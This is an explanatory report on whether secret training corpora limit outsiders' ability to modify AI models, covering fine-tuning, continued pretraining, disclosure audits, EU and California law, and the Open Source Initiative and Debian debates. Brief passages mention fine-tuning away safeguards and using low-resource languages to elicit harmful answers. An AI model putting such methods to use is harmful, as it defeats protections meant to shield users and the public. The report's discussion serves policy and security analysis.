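# Does Keeping Training Data Secret Limit Who Can Modify an AI Model?

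## What is a training corpus, and what does it take to modify a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to make these predictions by training on a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus, rather than by following rules written by hand. For a current model, the corpus runs to trillions of words and word fragments. Most developers of leading models keep the corpus secret, but several of them publish the finished model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Does lacking the corpus limit what outsiders can do, leaving the power to change the model with its developer? The answer depends on how a model is made and what counts as changing it.

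### How a developer makes a model

The program contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine what the model does. A large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on which more than 100 experts advised, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect text and clean it by removing duplicates, reducing harmful content and balancing topics and sources.

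Pretraining comes next, and it takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. It then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Write θ for all the weights together and x for a stretch of text made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on. The error on that stretch is

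L(θ; x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

and each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ; x), where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (Working systems use more elaborate steps, but the ingredients are the same.) The program repeats this for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions.

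Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Recent projects divide training into more stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in six: pretraining, "mid-training", an extension to longer inputs, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Mid-training usually means training on specialised text, such as code or mathematics, after the main pretraining run.

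These later stages have their own data, so "the training data" can mean different things. Blankvoort (2026) points out in *Assessing data transparency* that developers often publish a model's fine-tuning data but keep its pretraining data proprietary. "Corpus" here means the pretraining text.

A finished model is a file of weights and a fairly short program for running them, and it answers questions without looking anything up in the corpus it was trained on. The training step described above needs only the current weights and some text, which doesn't have to come from that corpus. Further training can therefore always begin without the original corpus. Whether it produces a good model has to be tested, because new training tends to damage old abilities, an effect researchers call forgetting.

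### Ways to change a finished model

In this report, leverage means what an outsider can change about a model without the developer's permission, and what resources the change requires. The methods range from changes that leave the model's weights as they are to rebuilding the whole model.

A user can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights, by giving it standing instructions or connecting it to a search engine or database. Bengio and colleagues note that developers themselves rely on databases of recent facts to keep large models up to date without repeating pretraining.

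In fine-tuning through a developer's service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on its own machines. Customers may be able to change the model a great deal at low cost, but only with the developer's permission, since they never hold the weights and the developer can end the arrangement whenever it wants. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, existing customers cannot start new training jobs after that date, and their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

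**Fine-tuning of downloaded weights.** An outsider who has the weights on a local machine chooses the examples and the method, and the developer has no technical means of stopping the work. The developer also can't recall the weights, because other people may have stored copies. A licence may still legally restrict what users do, as Meta's does for its Llama models. Fine-tuning can require little data. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model. People can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

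**Continued pretraining** is further training on a large amount of raw text, for instance in a new language. It changes a model more deeply than fine-tuning does. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent case. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre had trained the first Apertus models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. For the new version, they trained the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on about 4 trillion more tokens (roughly 27% of the original amount) and the larger, with 70 billion, on about 2 trillion more (roughly 13%). The models can now take in images and sound and accept inputs four times as long, though the overall design of the network stayed the same.

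The Apertus team had its own corpus, but other developers have continued training models whose corpora they have never seen. BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, started from Google's Gemma 2, and version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION started from Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A common way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier is replay, which mixes data similar to the earlier training data into the new text. Lacking the original corpus might most obviously be a handicap at this step.

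**Direct editing and merging.** Some changes need little or no training. An editing method calculates a small change to particular weights so that the model gives a different answer about, say, one person's employer. Merging combines models that share a design and usually an ancestor. The simplest form averages their weights, θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets each model's share. Developers also average weights in their own models. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, includes both raw and averaged versions of its final model.

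**Retraining from scratch** means starting from random weights and repeating all of the training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. Retraining also requires a corpus, but the builder can use someone else's. About 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus behind *Motif 3* (2026) came from collections published by the chip company NVIDIA, and the SwaFlow group trained on Dolma 3 Mix, a public corpus whose licence allows redistribution. These were new models, however, and recreating an existing model as it would have been without certain documents requires that model's own corpus or something very close to it.

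| Kind of change | Weights | Computing power | New data | Original corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and search tools | Not needed | Only what running the model takes | Instructions or documents | Not needed |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Stay with the developer | The developer's, for a fee | A set of examples | Not needed by the customer |
| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Needed | Small to moderate | From about a thousand examples | Not needed to begin |
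| Continued pretraining | Needed | Large | Up to trillions of tokens | Not needed to begin; similar text can reduce forgetting |
| Editing or merging | Needed | Small | A fact to change, or a second model | Not needed to begin |
| Retraining from scratch | Not needed | Very large | A full corpus | Needed to recreate a particular model; a new model can use another corpus |

The table lists the minimum each method needs to run. It doesn't show how much better some of them would work with the original corpus, which is harder to determine.

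### Open and closed weights, public and secret corpora

A developer decides separately whether to release the weights and whether to release the corpus. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases the corpus. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code. Releasing open weights alone is more common. Of the 41 releases that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) selected for audit, 27 offered weights with only limited access to the other components.

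| | Public corpus | Secret corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Apertus 1.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| **Closed weights** | No notable example | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Apertus 1.5 is fully open, and its makers list every training dataset for download. On its Kimi site, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model, with about three trillion weights. Moonshot put those weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For the previous version, Kimi K3, it released the method of collecting the training datasets but not the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

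Claude Fable 5.2 is at the opposite extreme from Apertus. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to use it, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's system card for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

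The remaining combination is closed weights with a public corpus. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) sorted current models by what their developers release in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an ETH Zurich survey mostly about whether publication helps users verify and repair models. They found no notable model with closed weights and open data, or even with closed weights and an open training pipeline. The closest case is a small academic project, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which published the recipes and test results for 48 training runs but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again.

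Both distinctions are matters of degree. "Closed" covers models that no outsider can use, models available only inside a single application, models that a customer's software can call, and models that a customer can also fine-tune on the developer's machines. "Public" data varies too. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer publishes a large part of it, or a list of sources precise enough for others to rebuild most of it. The corpus of Soofi S, the German-English model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), is overwhelmingly public but includes a commercially licensed part that the developers cannot pass on.

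The effect of keeping a corpus secret may well depend on whether the model's weights are public. Outsiders cannot modify Claude Fable 5.2 because they do not have its weights. They still could not modify it if Anthropic published the corpus, though a rich competitor could use the text to train another model. Outsiders have the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but not its corpus, so any limit that comes from the secrecy of the corpus should appear there. Researchers can modify Apertus and other fully open models with and without the original data and measure the difference, but nobody outside Moonshot can run that experiment on Kimi.

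### Three senses of withholding

People use "withholding training data" for three different acts, and the arguments about one often do not carry over to the others.

If a developer does not publish its training corpus, outsiders cannot obtain the text in the form the developer used. Some developers publish a description instead. For example, Anthropic (2026) issued a summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 that gives the collection period, March 2024 to July 2026, and describes the kinds of online sources. Such a summary may interest copyright holders, but nobody can train a model on it.

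A developer may also leave material out before training, usually to keep the model from acquiring some ability. This is called data filtering. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Filtering does not require secrecy, since a developer could filter a corpus heavily and publish every document that remained. An outsider who wants to add the missing ability has to find suitable text elsewhere, because the filtered corpus would not help even if it were public.

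Finally, data owners may refuse to let developers use their data. They usually do this through a file called robots.txt, in which a website's operator states which automated visitors may collect its pages. Anthropic says that its crawler follows these instructions. The Apertus team also applied such refusals retroactively, to pages that earlier crawls had already gathered. Here the developer is the one who lacks the data, and any leverage belongs to authors, publishers and site owners, few of whom will ever work with a model's weights.

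This report mainly covers a developer's decision not to publish its training corpus. It also covers filtering and refusal where they affect what outsiders can change in a model.

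## Why do developers withhold their corpora, and how much do they disclose?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on the GPT-3 language model listed the five training datasets and each one's share of the training. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had no such list. OpenAI wrote that it would give no details of how it built the dataset, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in research on language model security, quotes OpenAI's general description of the data as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". The study also reports that many providers no longer give details.

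The companies' documents have grown longer since then, but not much more specific. Anthropic's phrase "proprietary mix" is one example. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI has posted a disclosure under a Californian law in which it sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (text that models generated). OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018.

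### Reasons for secrecy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the fullest recent statement of the competitive reason in its lawsuit against California over that law, filed at the end of December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI told the court that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". Popular AI reports that xAI argued in a later brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, since Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which high-quality proprietary data improved a model. But xAI fears that a competitor will train a better model of its own, which has little to do with anyone altering xAI's model, Grok.

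The safety reason is harder to assess, because OpenAI did not explain in 2023 how a published dataset would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also accept security as a legitimate reason for secrecy. Zingg and colleagues describe one way a public corpus could help an attacker. Models are easier to trick into harmful answers in languages that were rare in their training data, probably because they learned enough of the language to reply but not enough to recognise a dangerous request. An attacker with the corpus could check which languages are rare in it and pick one. That saves some effort, but an attacker without the corpus can try one language after another. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open weights help attackers more than open data does.

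Bengio and colleagues give a reason that developers have less interest in stating, which is that secrecy can conceal questionable practices, including training on copyrighted or unlicensed work. If a developer publishes its corpus, any author can search it, and a match is proof that the developer used the work. Zingg and colleagues point out that this is much harder to prove without the corpus. Such claims can lead to large payments, such as the $1.5 billion for which Anthropic settled one case over its training data. Secrecy does not prevent lawsuits, however. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes three that publishers and authors brought over books they say were pirated to train xAI's model. Still, Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish.

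Some developers would like to publish their whole corpus but can't. NVIDIA releases most of the data for its Nemotron 3 models but holds some back because it lacks the right to redistribute it. The commercially licensed part of the Soofi S corpus is a similar case. A licence can also change after a developer has trained on the data, as happened with a collection of Finnish news text. Owners of valuable private data are unlikely to agree to its publication, so a developer who insists on a fully public corpus may have to accept a weaker model. According to Zingg and colleagues, some developers have settled on publishing most of their data instead.

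Developers also withhold corpora to protect privacy. Text from the web contains names, addresses and other personal details, and the software that removes them misses some and also deletes harmless text. Publishing the corpus would give the remaining details to anyone who downloaded it. Keeping it secret protects people only partly, because researchers have extracted passages of training text from closed models by querying them.

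No developer says in these statements that it keeps its corpus secret to stop outsiders from modifying its models. If secrecy has that effect, it is a by-product of decisions developers made for other reasons.

### The argument that secrecy limits modification

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. The corpus largely determines what a model knows and how it behaves.
2. People who change one thing about a model usually want to keep the rest. Replay limits forgetting, and no replay text is more like the original than the original itself.
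3. Some changes concern the corpus directly. Nobody can retrain a model without a particular set of documents, or trace a bad habit to the text that caused it, without knowing what the corpus contained.
4. The developer has the corpus and outsiders do not. Outsiders therefore pay more for the same change, get a worse result, or cannot make the change at all.
5. Publishing the weights does not remove this disadvantage, so the developer of an open-weight model keeps part of the control that it appears to have given away.

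Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise that training data shapes a model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write that the data's characteristics "hugely impact" it. But that premise concerns the contents of the corpus, which shaped the weights whether or not anyone later published them. The argument depends much more on the claim that the original text works better than any substitute available to outsiders. If ordinary web text preserves a model's existing abilities nearly as well, outsiders lose little in most projects. They still couldn't make changes that concern the corpus directly, but few people who modify models attempt those.

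Few people have made this argument about corpora in particular. Most of the policy debate about modifying AI models has been about weights. The best-known paper from that debate, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), warns that some future models will be too dangerous to release. It states a general version of the premise, that the more components a developer releases, the easier it is for others to reproduce, modify and use the model. But when it discusses particular components, it connects modification with the weights. It defines an "open-source" model as one whose weights and design are public, and warns that people will fine-tune such a model to remove its safeguards or add dangerous abilities, which they could do without the corpus.

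In an appendix to the same paper, Seger and colleagues list what each component allows people to do. They write that anyone with the trained weights and the model's design can run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. The training data lets people study what went into the model and, if they also have the design and the training code, train it themselves. On this account, fine-tuning doesn't require the corpus. The appendix doesn't cover whether fine-tuning would work better with it.

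The US government's main report on the subject takes a similar view. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. In the background chapter, NTIA explains that once weights are public, people can customise a model in ways its developer never planned. For example, they can supply text from a language or culture that the original corpus left out and fine-tune the model on it. The chapter also lists methods that need no new data, such as storing the weights less precisely, removing some of them, or merging several models. NTIA treats training data as a separate component that a developer may or may not release, and does not say that customisation depends on it.

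In its comments to NTIA, the software industry's trade association, SIIA (2024), wrote that discussions of openness should include training data, code and other elements that affect "the ability of end users to modify models for different applications". It did not say how data affects that ability. The link between data and modification has received more attention in the dispute over the Open Source AI Definition, a standard for which AI systems count as "open source".

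More recent work has not changed this much. Zingg and colleagues say that the freedom to customise a model comes from its weights. They expect open data to help mainly those who want to train their own model, such as a government that does not want to depend on foreign suppliers. They also suggest that a model with public weights, public code and a secret corpus may be the best choice for some users. The argument in the numbered list is therefore a reconstruction from premises that different people have defended separately, and its central claim about the value of the original text needs experimental support.

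### How much developers disclose

A secret corpus would matter less to outsiders if developers described it well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty of these cover how a company acquired and processed its data and what the resulting dataset contains. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

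Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall from 58. But they also found that some companies no longer disclosed facts they had disclosed before. Among the companies scored in both years, Meta fell by 29 points and the French company Mistral by 37.

Companies that publish weights scored higher on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM, which scored 95, and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. An outsider who wants to modify a popular open-weight model will therefore probably be working with one of the less documented ones.

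A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), looks at individual models. Islam and Zaman examined 41 releases from 17 model families using 24 of the Transparency Index's indicators. They applied these only to pretraining, so a developer got no credit for describing its fine-tuning data. An AI model provisionally scored each release from its technical report and other official documents, and both researchers then checked every score.

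The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average, and the 14 that the auditors classed as open source or reproducible met 16.07. The best open-weight release scored 10, below the other group's lowest score of 14. Part of this gap comes from how the auditors formed the groups. To count as open source or reproducible, a release had to offer substantial access to its training code and data, or enough information for others to reproduce them. Releases also earn points for the same things on some indicators. The auditors therefore say that the comparison cannot show that openness causes developers to write better documentation.

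The results for single indicators are more useful to someone who wants to modify a model:

| What the developer documented | Open weights (of 27) | Open source or reproducible (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Why it processed the data | 14 | 14 |
| How it processed the data | 10 | 14 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or type of text | 0 | 3 |
| Enough for others to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
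| Training code | 0 | 14 |

Open-weight developers disclose the size of their corpora most readily, but size helps little in choosing text for further training. The shares of different languages and types of text would help far more, but almost no developer gives them in full. The second group also scores badly on those two rows, but this matters less because anyone who has the data can count the languages.

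Developers don't reliably disclose more over time, either. *What Carries Forward?* makes 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family. Disclosure scores fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama models fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and gave the sampling proportion for each. For Llama 3.1, it explained more about how it cleaned the text but gave proportions only for broad categories.

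A company's score may have fallen even if it kept the same practices and withdrew nothing, because the auditors counted older documents only if the developer had stated that they still applied to the new release. The sample also favours well-documented models, since nearly every entry had to have a technical report. Disclosure across all open-weight models may well be worse than in this sample.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the data description that the Open Source AI Definition calls for.

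### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in general terms. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though small companies can provide a shorter list. Developers do not have to identify individual works or publish any of the text.

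The Act exempts developers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build products on the model. They must still provide the summary. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are mostly the largest. A developer can qualify without releasing the corpus, by publishing the weights under an open licence along with information about the model's design and use. Zingg and colleagues worry that lighter duties will mean less scrutiny of open models. The exemption also has an odd consequence for people who modify models, because developers of smaller open-source models, which are the easiest to modify, don't have to tell companies that build on them where the training data came from or how it was selected.

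California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish what it calls a high-level summary of the data used to train systems released since the start of 2022. According to Popular AI, the summary's 12 topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no general exemption for open-weight models or small companies. It also applies to people who substantially modify a system and make it available to Californians, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. An outsider who fine-tunes an open-weight model and releases the result may therefore have to publish a summary too. The law sets no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general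 unfair competition law.

xAI's suit will help to decide how much detail California can demand. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A trade secret, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, is information that a company has kept from its competitors and that gives it an advantage for that reason. AB 2013 makes no exception for such information. California replies that it wants only general facts about a product and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

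On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's disclosure law while xAI's case continues. According to Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would ruin it. Their compliance may also show how little a company can get away with disclosing. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

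Both sides in the case argue about competitors and consumers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the law, says the public needs to know how these systems work and that large companies control that information. Nobody in the case appears to have argued that users need the summaries to modify a model.

### Could someone modifying a model use a summary?

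People modifying a model could use some of what developers disclose. The dates of collection show roughly where the model's knowledge stops, so a person updating it knows which years of news to add. The names of public datasets are more useful, because anyone can download those datasets and mix them into further training. The EU's list of domains gives a rough idea of which websites contributed the most text, but it is a poor guide for collecting that text again, since pages change or disappear and owners may no longer allow collection.

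The summaries leave out most of what would help someone build a similar corpus. Neither law requires developers to disclose the proportions of their sources or publish their filtering code. The mixture and filtering determine how the text a model learned from differs from a raw web crawl. Blankvoort distinguishes four levels of disclosure by whom they serve. A list of sources mainly helps people checking whether a developer had the rights to its data, an exact mixture helps theoretical study, the filtering method helps replication, and the full dataset helps people who develop open-source models. The legal summaries are closest to the list of sources, which is unsurprising because lawmakers had copyright holders, among others, in mind.

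The way companies write these summaries makes them even less useful. OpenAI's California disclosure covers all of its systems together, so it doesn't describe the corpus of any one model. If a developer summarized an open-weight model's data in the same way, someone who wanted to extend the model to another language would learn almost nothing about how much of that language was already in its training data.

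xAI's own argument implies that a more detailed summary would be useful. If a list of sources can show a rival which data to collect, it can also help someone choose text for continued pretraining. Meta published that kind of information voluntarily with the first Llama in 2023, and its named sources and sampling proportions went further than either law now requires.

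## Is the corpus what people use when they modify a model?

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and edit. A compiler translates it into a binary, which a computer can run but people can barely read. If a company released only the binary, everyone might have the legal right to change the program, but few people outside the company could do so. Open-source rules exist partly to prevent this. The GNU General Public License, one of the main free-software licences, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications", as quoted in an All Things Open article on AI. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for open-source software, has a similar rule.

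For an ordinary program, the form people use to make changes is clearly the source code. For a model, it could be the weights, the corpus, the code that cleaned the corpus and ran the training, or some combination. If it is the corpus, an open-weight model with a secret corpus resembles a binary without its source, and the developer has kept much of the practical power to change the model. If it is the weights, releasing them gives that power to others.

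### The Open Source Initiative's answer

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody clearly knew what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was when the work began, so OSI asked volunteers to help find out. The volunteers judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modification than access to the data.

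Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires a developer to release the weights, the code and "data information", which must be enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in InfoQ, 2024). The developer must also release the data itself where the law allows. Publishing the weights alone doesn't remove these duties, because "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information behind them.

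OSI sorts training data into four classes and sets a different duty for each:

| Class of data | What other people can do with it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, keep, change and share it | The data |
| Public | Inspect it while it remains available | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Acquire it, sometimes for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
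| Unshareable | Nothing, because the developer cannot pass it on | A detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected it |

Most of the controversy concerns data that developers can't share. OSI gives the example of a hospital, which can't publish its patients' records but can describe them closely enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. OSI adds that many laws permit training on a work but not redistributing it, and that text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. OSI argues that if every open-source model had to come with its complete corpus, developers could train such models only on open data, and the models would fill a tiny niche.

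OSI also rejects the comparison between data and source code. People write the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it. A language model acquires its behaviour during training, in ways its makers often cannot predict, and even they have trouble repeating the process exactly.

The definition is stricter than this argument might suggest. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. Mozilla's later review of notable open releases also suggests the definition is strict. Neither OSI nor its critics accept an open-weight model as open source if its corpus is secret and undescribed. They disagree about whether a model qualifies when its developer describes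 all the training data and shares whatever it legally can.

### The critics and the replies to them

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, argued that AI didn't need a new definition because the original works if people treat training data as source code. Sam Johnston, an engineer who campaigned against the new definition, also held that the data is part of the source. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licence, said in October 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data and the scripts for processing it gave users the same freedoms. It accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records, in which case it would call the application nonfree but might still consider using it justified. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GNU licence, objected that the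 new definition requires too little disclosure of training sets for the public to reproduce how a system was built.

These objections are partly about openness as a principle, but a comment on OSI's forum, under *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, is more directly about modification. That draft made the training data optional but "appreciated". The commenter distinguished running a model from having the freedom to change it, and described changing it by "transforming, reducing, or expanding the training data". A person with only the weights can add new text through further training, but cannot remove old text from the corpus and train again. Version 1.0 partly addresses the complaint by requiring developers to share open data, but the freedom to change a model remains incomplete wherever the data can't be shared.

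A commenter in the forum discussion *Training data access* gave a practical reason not to treat the corpus as source. Under open-source rules, anyone who passes on a program must also be able to supply its source. If the corpus were source, everyone who included the model in a product would have to ensure that the dataset stayed available, even after its original host took it down. The commenter thought this would obstruct software freedom more than help it. That is a reasonable worry about small distributors, but it concerns the burden of supplying a corpus, not how useful the corpus would be to someone who had it.

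OSI replies that outsiders can use the code and data information to build an altered version, for instance by dropping all the nonpublic data and training a new system on the public part. OSI concedes more to the critics here than it may seem to, because it treats changing the corpus as a real way of modifying a model. The outsider would also have to pay for a complete training run.

Both sides appeal to equality, but they compare different people. OSI says the source-code rule is meant to give everyone the same ability as the original developers to make an altered version. When the training data can't be shared, that equality is lost because only the developer can retrain on the original text. OSI defends the exception by saying that it puts open-source AI on equal terms with proprietary AI, because both can train on the same kinds of data. That makes rival developers equal, but it doesn't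 help a person who has downloaded a model and wants to change it.

### Debian's proposal

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, had to consider the question because it decides which files to ship. It applies the Debian Free Software Guidelines, from which OSI adapted the Open Source Definition in the 1990s. Software that meets the guidelines can enter the archive's "main" section, which is Debian proper. A separate section, "non-free", holds software that Debian may legally distribute but that doesn't meet them.

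In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a resolution for members to vote on. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), eight members seconded it. Zhou's text, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), applied to every kind of AI model, including systems that recognise images or speech. It would have kept freely licensed models out of main if they lacked either publicly accessible training data or the original training program, but it didn't decide whether they could go into non-free. An appendix on Debian's website notes that such a model might satisfy OSI's definition and still fail Zhou's.

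In another appendix that Debian published, Zhou compares training a model to compiling a program. A compiler turns a source file into a binary, and training software turns a corpus into weights. Zhou concludes that the corpus is the source code, and that the corpus and training software together are the preferred form for modification.

Zhou accepted that fine-tuning usually needs neither the original data nor the original software. But the appendix lists changes for which, Zhou argued, the model alone is not enough:

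- replacing the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, for example to support a new language;
- changing how much text the model can take in at once;
- changing how it keeps track of the order of words;
- improving its overall design.

Zhou wrote that treating fine-tuning as the only kind of modification excludes the minority of expert users who could improve a model more fundamentally. The appendix adds that, without the data and software, only the original developer could repair a security flaw or a harmful bias at that level.

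The compiling analogy is accurate in that developers shape a model largely by choosing its corpus, but it fails on cost. A programmer who has the source code can discard the binary because compiling it again costs little, whereas someone who has only the corpus of a leading model must spend heavily on computing power to produce a usable model. Developers avoid that expense even when they have the corpus. The Apertus team had its entire corpus, yet it built version 1.5 by continuing from the existing weights. If the preferred form is whatever a well-equipped developer would choose to work with, for most changes it is the weights together with the data.

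### Spam filters and lost source code

Another Debian developer, Sam Hartman, gave an example from everyday use in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*. Hartman runs an email filter that includes two small machine-learning models, and corrects the models by giving them more messages. Hartman keeps many of the old messages, but not all, and never goes back to them to make a change. If Hartman published the filter and handled bug reports the same way, the weights would be a reasonable preferred form.

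The example is sound, but one of its two models is unusually favourable to Hartman's side. A Bayesian spam filter works by counting. For each word w, it records how many spam messages and how many wanted messages contained the word, and it compares

n_spam(w) / N_spam with n_wanted(w) / N_wanted

where N_spam and N_wanted are the total numbers of messages of each kind. If the first fraction is much larger, the word is evidence of spam. When the user marks a new message as spam, the filter adds one to N_spam and one to the count for each word in the message. The final counts are the same as if the filter had seen every message at once, in any order, so new training can't damage what it learned earlier.

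Neural networks, including Hartman's second model, have no such guarantee. Each step of training changes weights that earlier text also shaped, which is why language models forget earlier training. Even the counting filter has limits, because making it count pairs of words would require the old messages again. This resembles the tokenizer problem on Zhou's list. Hartman's example proves that people can prefer to modify a model through its stored numbers, but it is little evidence of how well this works for a large language model.

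Russ Allbery did not dispute the facts about spam filters. Allbery wrote in the same discussion that Debian has made exceptions for files whose source was lost, but would be very unlikely to accept a binary whose makers had deliberately deleted the source to avoid supplying it. In Allbery's view, the guidelines are meant to ensure that people have meaningful and useful source code, as well as to put everyone on an equal footing.

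Hartman found the implication hard to accept. People will never put most of the email in a filter's training data under a free licence, and a filter trained only on freely licensed email would work much less well. On Allbery's view, a good Bayesian filter might therefore never count as free software, however committed its maker was to freedom. "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong," Hartman wrote in a later message. Hartman argued that users had accepted before that they must give up some convenient products, but not that an entire type of useful software could never be free.

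### Why Debian didn't vote

Hartman drafted an alternative based on whether people could modify a model in practice. Aigars Mahinovs drafted one closer to OSI's approach. Mahinovs (2025) wanted free software for running the model, training it and gathering its data, but did not require all the data to be free. Neither draft attracted enough support.

Debian also faced practical problems. On Debian's mailing list in February 2025, Stefano Zacchiroli said that the dataset of a high-quality language model would be too large for Debian to distribute, even if the model were completely free. Another member replied that models with open data, such as OLMo 2 and the Pleias models, already existed, but their existence didn't solve the storage problem. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, on the Linux news site LWN, geofft (2025) pointed out that Zhou's text was unclear about data that anyone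 can read but nobody may freely redistribute. Ian Jackson, a Debian member, had taken the text to mean that the data itself must be in main, which would exclude a model whose public corpus included ordinary copyrighted web pages.

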